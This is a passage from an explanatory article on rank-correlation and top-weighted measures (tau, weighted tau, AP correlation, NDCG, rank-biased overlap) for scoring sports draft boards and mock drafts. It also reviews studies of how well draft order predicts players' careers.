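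Gamma equals Somers' D when the board has no ties, but it is a poor choice for boards with tiers. Suppose an analyst puts A and C in a top tier and the other six players in a bottom tier. All 12 pairs that span the tiers are in the right order, so gamma is a perfect 1, even though the analyst left the other 16 pairs tied. Somers' D is 12/25, or 0.48, and concordance is 0.74. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) calls gamma "forgetful" for this reason.

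Concordance has its own drawback when many players finish with zero, because it can hide which kinds of pairs the board got right. In the invented class, 15 of the 25 comparable pairs match a player who finished with zero against one who did not, and the board got 8 of them right, barely better than chance. The other 10 pairs match two players who both had careers, and the board got 8 of those right too. The overall figure of 0.64 hides that this analyst was good at ordering the successful players but poor at spotting the failures. With 54 percent of players at zero, about 70 percent of comparable pairs would match a zero against a nonzero. Concordance for a hockey draft therefore mostly measures how well the board predicted who would reach the league, so the two groups of pairs are worth reporting separately.

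Tau-a is still useful for comparing two boards on the same class. Newson shows that if neither board has ties, half the difference between their tau-a scores equals the share of pairs that only the first board ordered correctly minus the share that only the second did. If one board scores 0.35 and another 0.25, the first ordered 5 more pairs in every 100 correctly. With only one small class, luck could easily produce a gap like that.

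### From a correlation to a chance of being right

Many studies report only a correlation, and most readers have little feel for what a correlation of 0.5 means. If both quantities follow a normal distribution (strictly, if they are jointly normal), there is an exact conversion. The chance that a random pair is in the right order is

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

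where *r* is the Pearson correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.5 the arcsine is π/6, so the chance is 1/2 + 1/6, or two in three.

The formula comes from a geometric argument. Each random pair of players can be plotted as a point, with the difference in their forecast scores on one axis and the difference in their outcomes on the other. The forecast has the pair in the right order if both differences have the same sign, which means the point is in the upper-right or lower-left quarter of the plot. When *r* is zero, the points form a round cloud and half of them fall in those two quarters. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the plot to make the cloud round again widens each of the two quarters from a right angle to π/2 + arcsin(*r*). The chance of a right order is the share of the full circle that these two angles cover, which is 1/2 +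 arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau | Chance that a random pair is in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 86% |

Tau is lower than the Pearson correlation in every row between 0 and 1, even though both describe the same relationship. Newson converts the two lecturers' tau-a of 0.70 into a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and remarks that 0.89 would look more impressive to an audience used to correlations. One draft study's tau is therefore not directly comparable with another's Pearson's *r*.

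The formula holds as long as some stretching or squeezing of each scale would make both quantities normal, because tau depends only on order and such rescaling leaves it unchanged. *r* is then the correlation after rescaling. The formula can therefore still work when career values are skewed, but not when many players have a value of zero, since no rescaling can separate players with the same value. For most draft outcomes the conversion is a rule of thumb, and counting the pairs directly is better when the data are available.

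The formula also describes pairs drawn at random from the whole draft class. Players with neighbouring ranks are much harder to put in the right order, so a board that orders two in three random pairs correctly will do little better than a coin flip on its 20th and 21st players.

### What a swap costs

Suppose the analyst had swapped B and C, moving the best player in the class from third to second. That would have corrected the order of two players with careers worth 0 and 30. If the analyst had instead swapped G and H, the last two names on the board, that would have corrected the order of two players with careers worth 0 and 2.

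| Measure | Original board | After swapping B and C | After swapping G and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Concordance | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Pearson correlation of board rank with career value | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean absolute rank error | 2.0 places | 1.75 places | 2.0 places |

Each swap corrects the order of one pair, so both swaps raise tau-a by the same amount, and both raise concordance by the same amount. But the two swaps would differ greatly for a team choosing second.

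The first swap raises rho more, but only because C and B finished six places apart, while H and G finished two apart. Rho does not depend on where on the list a mistake occurs. If there are no ties, reversing the first and second players on an otherwise perfect board lowers rho by exactly as much as reversing the 51st and 52nd, and the same is true of tau. Top-weighted measures are designed to correct this.

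Rank correlations also don't measure how much better one career was than another. If C's career had been worth 300 instead of 30, neither rho nor any version of tau would change, because he would still have had the best career in the class and the board would still have ranked him third.

### Lists with different players

Kendall designed tau to compare two rankings of the same objects, but a board of 150 names and a draft of 250 picks don't contain the same players. The analyst can either score only the players on both lists or treat everyone missing from the board as tied for last.

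The two methods can give very different answers. If the example board had stopped after four names, A to D, three of the six pairs among them would be in the right order, for a concordance of 0.50. Treating E, F, G and H as tied for fifth adds the pairs of one listed and one unlisted player, and concordance rises to 0.66. That is slightly better than the full board's 0.64, because the full board's order for its bottom four was worse than chance.

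Scoring only the shared names is riskier because it doesn't penalise an analyst for leaving out a future star, which may be the worst mistake on the board. Treating missing players as tied for last penalises that omission, but it assumes the analyst rated every missing player below every listed one. That assumption is usually reasonable for a big board that aims to list the best 150 prospects, but less so for a list that covers only some positions.

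### Pearson correlation and average error

A Pearson correlation between board rank and career value takes into account how valuable each career was. For the invented class it is 0.40, with the sign reversed because a low rank number means a better prospect. Correcting the mistake about C raises it to 0.57, while correcting the one about H raises it only to 0.41.

This sensitivity also lets one career dominate the result. If C had been worth 300, the correlation would fall from 0.40 to 0.26 and would depend almost entirely on where the board put him. The correlation also measures how closely the points fit a straight line, but value falls steeply over the first places on the board and then levels off, so even a perfect board would score only 0.85 in this class. Newson warns that a forecaster whose predictions have a perfect but curved relationship to the outcome can even get a lower Pearson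 correlation than a worse forecaster whose relationship is straighter. Replacing each rank with its value on an expected value curve removes much of the curvature but doesn't reduce the influence of a single great career.

Mean absolute rank error is the average gap between a player's board rank and his outcome rank:

$$\text{mean absolute rank error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i| = \frac{16}{8} = 2.0$$

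An average error of two places is easy to understand. Because the gaps are not squared, B's collapse accounts for 5 of the 16 places, less than a third of the total error, compared with nearly half under rho. But like rho, the measure does not account for career value, and it gives a one-place error at the top of the board the same weight as one at the bottom.

The average error can also stay the same when a ranking improves. Swapping G and H puts one more pair in the right order but leaves the average error at 2.0, because H moves one place closer to his outcome rank of 5 while G moves one place away from the shared rank of 7. Because of ties, a perfect board would have an average error of 0.25 instead of zero.

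The average error also grows with the length of the list. With no ties, a random ordering misses by an average of about a third of the number of players. An average miss of 20 places is therefore no better than chance in a class of 60, but a very good result in a class of 250.

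## How can a score reward getting the top of the list right?

Mistakes near the top of a draft ranking matter most, because the gaps in talent are widest there and teams give up more in trades and pay higher salaries for early picks. The effect is probably strongest in basketball, where a team has 15 players and only five play at a time. Fisher and Montague argue that a small mistake at the top of a draft is at least as bad as a large one at the end.

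Top-weighted measures penalize a mistake near the top of the list more than a similar mistake lower down. In the invented class of eight, the board ranked the players A to H, and their careers were worth 12, 0, 30, 5, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Ranking B ahead of A would lower tau-a from 0.25 to 0.18, and so would ranking E ahead of D. But only the first mistake would change whom a team following the board took with the first pick. It would take B, whose career was worth 0, instead of A, whose career was worth 12.

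### Weighting the pairs

The simplest change is to weight each pair of players in Kendall's tau. Shieh proposed this in 1998, multiplying the weights of the two items in each pair. But if each player's weight is 1 divided by his rank, the pair ranked 1st and 250th has a weight of 1/250, about the same as the pair ranked 15th and 16th (1/240). Confusing the best player in the class with the worst is a far more serious mistake than confusing two neighbours.

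In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Sebastiano Vigna therefore adds the two weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}, \qquad \tau_w = \frac{C_w - D_w}{\sqrt{U_w V_w}}$$

Here *r* is a player's rank, *C<sub>w</sub>* is the total weight of the pairs in the right order, and *D<sub>w</sub>* is the total weight of those in the wrong order. *U<sub>w</sub>* is the total weight of the pairs not tied on the board, and *V<sub>w</sub>* is the total weight of those not tied in the outcome, so the formula is a weighted tau-b. The pair of the 1st and 250th players now has a weight of 1.004, and the pair of the 15th and 16th has a weight of 0.129.

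The analyst still has to decide whether to base the weights on the board's ranks or the outcome's. Using the board's ranks heavily penalizes putting a failure near the top, as this board did with B, while using the outcome's heavily penalizes underrating a star. The example board scores 0.34 with its own ranks and 0.37 with the outcome's. Vigna averages the two when there is no obvious reason to prefer either, which gives 0.35. The mistake about A lowers that average to 0.12, and the mistake about D lowers it only to 0.30. SciPy, a scientific software library for Python, uses his 1/rank weights by default.

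How fast the weights fall can decide the result. Vigna ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, a measure of a page's importance. The two top-20 lists shared 18 pages, but ordinary tau was only 0.75 because the order of obscure pages was noisy. Weights of 1/rank raised the correlation to 0.95. Weights that fell more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank, gave only 0.76. Weights that fell with the square of the rank gave 1.00 for this pair and almost every other pair of sensible rankings he compared, so the score could not distinguish those rankings.

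### Average-precision correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, object that weights like Shieh's are arbitrary and hard to choose. Their alternative, average-precision (AP) correlation, starts from a simple experiment. Pick any player on the board except the top one, then pick at random one of the players ranked above him, and check whether the pair is in the right order. Ordinary tau draws both players from the whole list. AP correlation is

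$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

where *C*(*i*) is the number of players above rank *i* whom the board correctly placed ahead of the player at rank *i*. The top matters more because there are fewer players above a high rank. A mistake between the first two players makes up the whole of the comparison at rank 2, but a single wrong pair at rank 50 is only one of 49.

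Yilmaz and colleagues give an example with eight items whose true order is 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Tau is 0.64 for both, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the method that scrambled the top and 0.77 for the one that scrambled the bottom. They found a similar problem in a real comparison of search engines, where a shortcut for ranking the engines had a fairly high tau of 0.73 with the full evaluation. The shortcut ordered the ten worst engines almost correctly, with a tau of 0.96, but tau was −0.38 among the ten best.

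When mistakes are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation is expected to equal tau, so a gap between the two indicates where in the list the mistakes are concentrated. Vigna shows that AP correlation is itself a weighted tau, in which a pair's weight depends only on the rank of the lower player, so an analyst who uses it is still choosing weights.

The original formula also assumes there are no ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) provides one version for measuring an observer's accuracy against a true order and another for measuring agreement between two observers. The accuracy version averages the score over every way of breaking the observer's ties. Applying the same averaging to the three players who finished tied at zero gives each tied pair half credit. The example board then scores 0.24, almost the same as its tau-a. The mistake about A would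 lower the score to −0.04, and the mistake about D would lower it to 0.18.

### Adding up career value

Weighted correlations, like ordinary ones, use only the order of the careers. A different family of measures adds up the careers themselves.

The simplest such score is the share of available value captured in the top *k*. The board's top three players, A, B and C, had careers worth 42 in total, and the best possible three, C, A and F, were worth 50, so the board captured 84 percent of the available value. Three players drawn at random would have a combined value of 21.4 on average. This measure is easy to explain and suits a team with a known number of early picks, but it does not account for the order within the top three or below it. Swapping D and E, who are both outside the top three, would leave the score unchanged.

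Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, developed this idea for search engines and added a discount, which reduces the value of an item the further down the list it appears. In the form that is now standard, discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v_i}{\log_2(1+i)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

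where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the career value of the player ranked *i*-th. Normalized DCG, or NDCG, is 1 for a perfect board. The discount leaves the first player's value intact, multiplies the second's by 0.63 and the third's by 0.5, and is down to 0.32 by the eighth. On the example board A contributes his full 12, C contributes 15 of his 30, and D, F and H add 5.6 between them. The total is 32.6, a perfect order would give 44.5, and NDCG is 0.733.

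The mistake about A would lower NDCG to 0.634, while the mistake about D would lower it only to 0.728. NDCG also differs between the two corrections that have the same effect on tau. Moving C ahead of B would raise NDCG to 0.82, while moving H ahead of G would raise it by less than 0.001.

The original formula divides by the logarithm of the rank itself and leaves the first item undiscounted. With base 2, the first and second ranks have the same weight, so the mistake about A does not lower the score. Analysts who report NDCG therefore need to state which formula they used.

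### Reading an NDCG score

An NDCG of 0.733 looks better than it is, because a random ordering of these eight players scores 0.633 on average and even the worst possible ordering scores 0.43. The example board is only 27 percent of the way from the random average to a perfect score of 1. With the mistake about A, it would score no better than chance.

The chance level also depends on the length of the list. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) proved that with the logarithmic discount, the NDCG of every ranking method, good or bad, approaches 1 as the list grows. NDCG can still show which of two substantially different methods is better, so it is still useful for comparing boards on the same large class. But a score of 0.9 means something different in a class of 250 than in a class of 60.

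NDCG also depends on where the outcome's scale starts. Adding 30 to every career in the example leaves the differences between players unchanged but raises the board's score from 0.733 to 0.927. Outcomes measured above replacement level have a meaningful zero point. If some values are negative, the best possible total can be close to zero or below it, and the ratio then means little. Search engine studies often transform a grade *v* into 2<sup>*v*</sup> − 1 to reward excellent results. This is harmless for grades from 0 to 3, but it would turn the value of C's career into about a billion.

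Finally, one great career can dominate the score. A board could rank C first, then the three failures B, E and G, and then H, D, F and A. It would have the best player right and everyone else in the worst possible order. Its tau-a would be −0.39 and its top three would capture only 30 of 50, but its NDCG would be 0.877, far above the original board's. This board would be better than the original for a team with the first pick, but much worse for a team picking second, after C has gone.

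### Comparing lists with different names

Mock drafts add a further difficulty, because the lists differ in length and name different players. Fisher and Montague collected 1,265 basketball mock drafts from 2009 to 2021, and 63 percent of them stopped at or before the end of the first round. Some of the players on the longer lists were never drafted. Fisher and Montague set three requirements for a suitable measure:

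- Mistakes early in the draft must count for more than mistakes late in it.
- The measure must cope with players who appear on only one of the lists, since neither list covers every eligible player.
- It must be able to compare lists of different lengths.

Average error in draft position counts a three-place miss the same at the top of the list as at the bottom. Logarithms can fix this weighting. Robinson (2020) points out in *Grinding the Bayes*, a study of 424 mock drafts for the 2018 football draft, that the gap between picks 1 and 4 is 47 times as large on a logarithmic scale as the gap between picks 101 and 104. But an undrafted player has no draft position to put into the formula. In basketball, some analysts assign him pick 61, and Fisher and Montague earlier used 65 and 66.

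They now regard any pick number assigned to undrafted players as fairly arbitrary. Only one player could have been 61st, but a 60-name mock draft usually includes several players who go undrafted. Assigning a number also penalizes long lists. If an analyst ranks a player 100th and he goes undrafted, treating him as the 61st pick produces an error of 39 places, even though the analyst correctly ranked him outside the top 60.

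Their preferred measure is rank-biased overlap (RBO), from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. It checks how many names two lists share in their top one, top two, top three and so on. If *X<sub>d</sub>* is the number of shared names in the top *d*, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{X_d}{d}$$

The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. The top counts for more partly because the first name is included at every depth, while the 31st is included only from depth 31 onward. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no names. As Vigna notes, RBO is not a correlation, so a reversed list does not score −1.

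*Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles* (Houben, 2025) lists 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 as common choices for *p*, which correspond to a reader who looks at about 5, 10 or 20 names. Fisher and Montague chose 0.98 for the 60 picks of the basketball draft. This puts 51 percent of the weight on the first 14 picks and 89 percent on all 60, leaving 11 percent for ranks after the 60th. The first pick has about 8 percent of the weight, the 14th has 2 percent and the 60th has 0.3 percent.

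The formula needs infinitely long lists, so Webber and colleagues also provide an extrapolated score for real ones. Suppose the shorter list has *s* names and the longer one *ℓ*. The extrapolated score is

$$\text{RBO}_{\text{ext}} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\ell} p^{d} A_d + p^{\ell} A_\ell$$

where the agreement *A<sub>d</sub>* is *X<sub>d</sub>*/*d* as far as depth *s*, and beyond that

$$A_d = \frac{X_d}{d} + \frac{X_s}{s}\left(1-\frac{s}{d}\right)$$

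The added term assumes that the missing names would have matched at the same rate as the known ones. Suppose a 30-name mock draft includes 27 of the first 30 players chosen, a match rate of 0.9, and 29 of its names have been chosen after 40 picks. The agreement at depth 40 is then 29/40 plus 0.9 × 10/40, or 0.95. The last term of the score extends the agreement at the end of the longer list to all greater depths.

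That assumption probably overrates short lists. Fisher and Montague say the second round is much harder to forecast than the first, so an author who stops after 30 picks is credited with accuracy he would be unlikely to achieve. Webber and colleagues also define the lowest and highest possible scores given the names available. Reporting both would show how much of the result is extrapolation.

Ties need a rule here too, since some boards put players in tiers. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, offer three. An analyst can treat tied players as truly sharing a rank, average the score over all ways of breaking the ties, or correct for the information lost to the ties. They recommend averaging when one list is the reference, such as the actual draft order. They also warn against breaking ties in both lists by the same arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical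 order, because this makes the lists look more alike than they are.

### What the basketball mock drafts showed

Fisher and Montague report rank-biased distance, which is 1 minus the extrapolated score, so lower is better. Forecasters' final mock drafts, published in the last 30 days before the draft, mostly had distances between 0.1 and 0.2, and these changed little from year to year.

For example, suppose a team uses the first pick on a player no one had listed, and the next 59 picks then follow a mock draft exactly, with each player taken one place later than predicted. The mock draft has every pick number wrong, but its distance from the actual draft is only about 0.08.

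Accuracy improved during the season, as information about players and teams came out. In 2019 it improved quickly until the end of the national college tournament and hardly at all afterwards. Well-known authors were usually among the most accurate.

Fisher and Montague also describe popular points systems for mock drafts, which reward exact matches. The Sporting News gave one point for matching a player with the right team at the right pick, and half a point if only the team or only the pick was right. FantasyPros also gave credit for predicting which positions a team would fill in the first round. These systems are easy to follow, but their point values are fairly arbitrary. In the example of the surprise first pick, a system that counted only exact pick numbers would give the mock draft zero.

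In a 2014 study of the football draft, Caudill and colleagues replaced each pick number with the salary attached to that pick and measured the distance between the forecast and actual salaries. Because salaries fall steeply at first, a one-place error near the top counts for more than one further down. If the first two picks earned $10 million and $9 million and the 31st and 32nd earned $2.1 million and $2 million, a one-place error at the top would be ten times as large. This ties the weights to money that teams spend. The method works for football's first round, which they studied. It works less well for basketball's second round, where teams and players negotiate the contracts and a team may draft a player early because he accepts its terms. Undrafted players also have no salary to enter.

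### Combining several rankings

Fisher and Montague also used rank-biased distance to compare two ways of combining mock drafts into one. The usual method is the Borda count. With 60 picks, a player gets 60 points from each author who ranks him first, 59 from each who ranks him second, and so on, with none from an author who leaves him out. Players are then ordered by their total points.

A single eccentric list can distort the result. One example combines five lists of the greatest basketball players ever, each with five names. Four resemble lists on popular websites, and the fifth ranks players by championships won and puts Robert Horry first. Horry gets five points from that list alone and finishes fifth overall, ahead of Kobe Bryant, who appears on three lists but has only four points.

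Their alternative borrows from ranked-choice elections. For each place in the combined list, every author votes for his highest-ranked remaining player. If no one has a majority, the player with the fewest votes drops out for that place, and his supporters' votes go to their next choices. For fifth place in the example, Bryant and Magic Johnson have two votes each and Horry has one. Horry drops out and his vote goes to Scottie Pippen, who also drops out. The vote then goes to Bryant, who wins three to two, and Horry ends up seventh.

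Combining real mock drafts by ranked choice produced lists that beat 75 percent of final mock drafts in an average season, while the Borda lists beat 68 percent. Among 26 regular entries, including the two combined lists, ranked choice came third and Borda sixth. The two authors ahead of ranked choice had each appeared in only three or four seasons, so combining drafts looks safer than trusting one author.

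The evidence that ranked choice is better than the Borda count is weaker. Ranked choice did better in nine of the 13 seasons and worse in four. If the methods were equally good, ranked choice would have a lead at least that large by chance about 13 percent of the time. These results all concern forecasts of the draft order, so they don't show which method would best predict careers.

### When the target is a career

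A score designed to compare two lists can go wrong when one of them is drawn from players' careers. The table shows how the two mistakes in the invented class affect each measure. The RBO scores use *p* = 0.9 and compare the board with the players in order of career value, averaging over ways of ordering the players tied at zero.

| Measure | Original board | B ahead of A | E ahead of D |
|---|---|---|---|
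| Tau-a | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Weighted tau | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| AP correlation | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| NDCG | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.728 |
| Value captured in the top three | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| RBO | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| RBO using career value | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Ordinary RBO penalizes the mistake about D but not the one about A. Neither A nor B was the best player in the class, so the board's top name is wrong whichever of them is listed first, and its top two names are the same in either order. RBO counts only shared names, so the score doesn't reflect that A's career was worth 12 and B's nothing. The mistake about D lowers the score because it pushes him out of the top four, where he belonged.

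Houben's remedy is to compare the total value of the two lists at each depth. One of his versions divides the smaller total by the larger. When the example board is compared with the best possible order, the ratios are 12/30 at depth one, 12/42 at depth two and 42/50 at depth three. Weighting these ratios as RBO does gives 0.84, and the mistake about A now lowers the score more than the mistake about D.

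A score that compares a ranking with players' careers should also treat missing players differently from one that compares two mock drafts. No one knows where a mock draft's author would have put a player he left out, but that player's career is known, so the score should include it by calculating the best possible order from the whole draft class. Järvelin and Kekäläinen insist on the same principle for search engines, where the ideal result includes relevant documents that the engine failed to find.

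If the example board had stopped after A, B, C and D, its NDCG would be 0.73 when measured against the best order of those four, but 0.67 when measured against the best four in the class, because the board left out F. Scoring only the top four also means the analyst doesn't have to guess an order for the unlisted players.

### Choosing a measure and a discount

Wang and colleagues observe that the logarithmic discount became standard without a firm theoretical reason. For search engines, a discount reflects how people read results, since fewer look further down the page. In a draft, the right weights depend on who will use the ranking. A team with the first pick needs to know who is best, while a team choosing 25th will never get the top few players and cares most about the order of those likely to be left. For the later team, a steep discount would put nearly all the weight on players it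 can't have.

The choice of discount is therefore a value judgement about which mistakes matter. It can also change which board scores higher. The board that had only C right, for example, beat the original on NDCG but lost to it on value in the top three. An analyst should choose the measure and its discount before looking at the results, and can then report results under a second discount to show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

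| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two orderings of the same players, with more weight on the top | Weighted tau or AP correlation | The weights and the treatment of ties |
| Score a big board against careers | NDCG, reported with its chance level | The discount, the depth and the outcome's zero point |
| Judge what a team with several early choices would have gained | Value captured in the top *k* | The number *k* |
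| Score a mock draft against the draft order | Extrapolated RBO | The parameter *p* |
| Express errors in a mock draft's first round in money | Salary-weighted distance | The pay scale |
| Measure how often a board orders any two players correctly | Concordance, without top-weighting | The treatment of unlisted players |

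## How well does draft order predict careers?

Draft order separates good prospects from poor ones fairly well over a whole draft, but it barely predicts which of two players picked close together will have the better career. Studies can therefore seem to contradict each other when some compare players picked far apart and others compare players picked close together. The systematic review *To draft or not to draft?* (2021) calls the findings mixed, and a recent study of the football draft concludes that a pick's value and the player's performance are unrelated.

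### A coin flip between neighbours

A team that trades up to take a cornerback is betting that he will be better than the next cornerback on the list. Massey and Thaler tested this assumption in football by comparing each player with the next one drafted at his position, using measures such as games started. Across all rounds, positions and years in their data, the earlier pick turned out better 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

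Yet the same study shows that early picks do much better than late ones. Massey and Thaler classified 17,998 player-seasons from drafted players' first five years by performance, including seasons when a player was out of the league. The median pick was 169th for seasons out of the league and got steadily earlier as performance improved, reaching 25th for Pro Bowl seasons. Early picks still fail often. First-round players had more seasons without a start (15.3 percent) than Pro Bowl seasons (12.8 percent).

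An earlier version of the study, dated 2005, gives 53 percent for all rounds and 58 percent for the first round. It averaged a player's starts per season over all the seasons the data covered, while the published version uses his first five seasons and gives 52 percent. The 58 percent figure is consistent with the published one because it covers only first-round players, who are easier to tell apart.

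Games started is a crude measure because two players who start every game are tied, even if one is far better. The blog post *Do NFL teams overvalue high draft picks?* raised this objection to the 2005 version, and its author took the finding about neighbouring players "with a grain of salt" for that reason. Ties are also common among late picks who never start, and counting each tie as half a win, as the 2005 version does, pulls the result towards 50 percent.

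PFF has since repeated the comparison with a finer measure, wins above replacement over a player's first four years. For the 2006 to 2018 drafts, the earlier pick was better than the next player at his position 51.6 percent of the time, so crude measurement does not explain the near coin flip. The result depended on how far apart the two players were:

| Pairs of consecutive players at a position | Earlier pick was better |
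|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.6% |
| Within five picks of each other | 49.7% |
| More than 30 picks apart | 55.5% |
| Earlier player picked in the top 100 | 53.7% |
| Earlier player picked after the top 100 | 50.2% |

Thirteen drafts contain roughly 3,000 such pairs, so luck could easily move the overall figure by almost two percentage points in either direction. The figures for the smaller groups are even less certain. So the 49.7 percent doesn't suggest that teams get close decisions backwards.

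### Why a coin flip is compatible with skill

A simple calculation shows how much skill a result of 52 percent allows. Suppose a draft has 250 players, and the correlation between their ranking and their careers is 0.5. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution once the ranks are converted into positions on a bell curve. The chance that the higher-ranked of two particular players has the better career is then

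$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,\Delta z}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where *r* is the correlation, Δ*z* is the distance between the two players on the ranking's bell curve in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value.

In Massey and Thaler's data, the median distance between consecutive players at the same position is seven picks, or 2.8 percent of the class. In the middle of a bell curve, where players are packed most tightly and the curve's height is about 0.4, seven places cover only 0.028/0.4, or 0.07 standard deviations. If draft order and career quality have a correlation of 0.5, the expected difference between the two careers is half of that, 0.035 standard deviations. Factors the ranking misses, such as injuries, coaching and hidden talent, add a difference between the players with a standard deviation of 1.22. The higher-ranked player therefore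 has the better career only about 51 percent of the time.

The same ranking does much better when the players are further apart:

| Players compared | Distance on the bell curve | Chance that the higher-ranked player does better |
|---|---|---|
| 122nd and 129th | 0.07 | 51% |
| 110th and 140th | 0.30 | 55% |
| 75th and 175th | 1.05 | 67% |
| 25th and 225th | 2.56 | 85% |
| 1st and 8th | 1.00 | 66% |

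The last row shows why neighbouring players are easier to order at the top. A bell curve has few players at its extremes, so the gaps between them are wide. The chance of ordering a pair correctly, averaged over all pairs seven places apart, is 52 percent, the same as Massey and Thaler's result.

The 2005 version of their study provides a further check, because it also compared each player with the fourth one drafted after him at his position. Consecutive players at a position were a little over eight picks apart on average, so these pairs were about 33 picks apart. The earlier pick started more games 58 percent of the time over all rounds and 69 percent of the time in the first round. The calculation also gives 58 percent for pairs 33 places apart, averaged over the whole list.

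This agreement does not prove that the correlation is 0.5. Real careers don't follow a bell curve, since many players finish with nothing, and the gaps in talent are probably much smaller at the bottom of a draft than at the top. It would also be hard to tell a poor ranking from a very good one with the neighbour test, even with thousands of pairs. For pairs seven places apart, a correlation of 0.3 would give 51 percent and a correlation of 0.7 would give 54 percent.

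In *Flipping Coins in the War Room*, Massey (2011) similarly told a sports analytics conference that "clearly there is skill involved" in the draft, but that picking players is chance at the margin. The margin matters to a team deciding whether to give up picks to move a few places, but it is a poor test of whether scouts know anything.

### Correlations over a whole draft

Boulier and colleagues measured the order of all the quarterbacks, and separately all the wide receivers, in each football draft from 1974 to 2005. They calculated Spearman's rho for every year between the order in which teams took the players and how their careers turned out by 2008. With the sign reversed so that a positive number means a good ranking, the yearly averages were:

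| Position | Outcome | Average rho |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | Years played | 0.56 |
| Quarterback | Passes thrown | 0.60 |
| Quarterback | Passer rating | 0.45 |
| Wide receiver | Years played | 0.57 |
| Wide receiver | Receiving yards | 0.60 |

By the rule of thumb for normal distributions, a rho of 0.6 means that teams put about 70 percent of random pairs of players at the same position in the right order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Passer rating gives the lowest figure partly because a few late picks had excellent ratings from very few passes. Kerwin Bell, the 180th pick in 1988, threw five passes in his career and had the highest rating of all 473 quarterbacks.

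The correlation was statistically significant in all 32 drafts for receivers, but in only 24 for quarterbacks' years played. An average draft had about 38 receivers and 15 quarterbacks. A correlation has to be about 0.5 to be significant with 15 players but only about 0.3 with 38, so the difference does not mean that teams judge receivers better.

The best careers came disproportionately from the top of the draft. The first 30 picks included 12 percent of the quarterbacks drafted from 1974 to 2002, but 46 percent of the 50 who went on to throw the most passes. Few very early picks were complete failures. Of the 94 quarterbacks taken in the first 60 picks, eight played fewer than three years.

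These correlations may slightly overstate how well teams rank prospects. The draft had 17 rounds until 1976 and 12 until 1992, and a longer draft includes more players with almost no chance of succeeding, who are easy to rank below the rest. If this effect were large, the correlations should have fallen when the draft shrank to seven rounds, but Boulier and colleagues found no reliable trend over the period.

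### How a study can find no correlation

Shaffer and Shaffer reached a much bleaker conclusion from the 2,544 players drafted between 2011 and 2020, writing that the league's valuation of draft positions is "not correlated at all with player performance". They measured performance using PFF's grades over a player's first four years, and the value of a pick using two trade charts and the rookie wage scale.

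For their headline result, they correlated the drop in value from each pick to the next with the corresponding change in grades. The correlations were 0.014 and 0.086 for the two trade charts and 0.043 for the wage scale.

But the same players' grades differed clearly between rounds, so draft position was related to performance. Differences between rounds accounted for 16% of the variation in grades (an eta squared of 0.16) and 19% of the variation in years in the league. The figure for grades corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4.

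Taking differences between neighbouring picks removes most of this relationship. Near the end of the first round and the start of the second, players' grades have a standard deviation of about 10 points. Even after averaging ten players at each pick, one from each draft, the difference between two neighbouring picks has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points from luck alone. A steady decline large enough to produce an eta squared of 0.16 would lower the expected grade by only about 0.1 points per pick. Such a decline is easier to see across 150 picks because, unlike luck, it accumulates from pick to pick.

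Massey and Thaler's curve of trade values can be used to estimate what Shaffer and Shaffer should have found if the trade charts were right. On this curve, the 10th pick is worth about half as much as the first, and the last pick of the first round about a fifth as much. The estimate assumes that average grades follow the curve exactly and that the curve explains 16 percent of the variation among individual players. With ten players at each pick and about 165 picks, the expected correlation between the differences is then only about 0.08, with a standard error of about the same size. All three reported correlations are consistent with that prediction, but a correlation of zero would be too.

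Shaffer and Shaffer also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favour no correlation over some correlation by factors of 5.6 to 10.5. This is evidence against a large correlation between the differences, but only weak evidence against a correlation of 0.08, which is all that even an accurate trade chart would produce.

Comparing players within rounds also hides much of the decline in grades. Shaffer and Shaffer found no difference in grades between the top, middle and bottom thirds of rounds. If grades fell by the same amount at every pick, differences between five rounds would explain 27 times as much variation as differences between thirds. Rounds explain 16 percent of the variation, so thirds would explain about 0.6 percent. A study of around 1,700 graded players would usually detect even an effect that small, so this result is some evidence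 that grades fall only slightly within a round.

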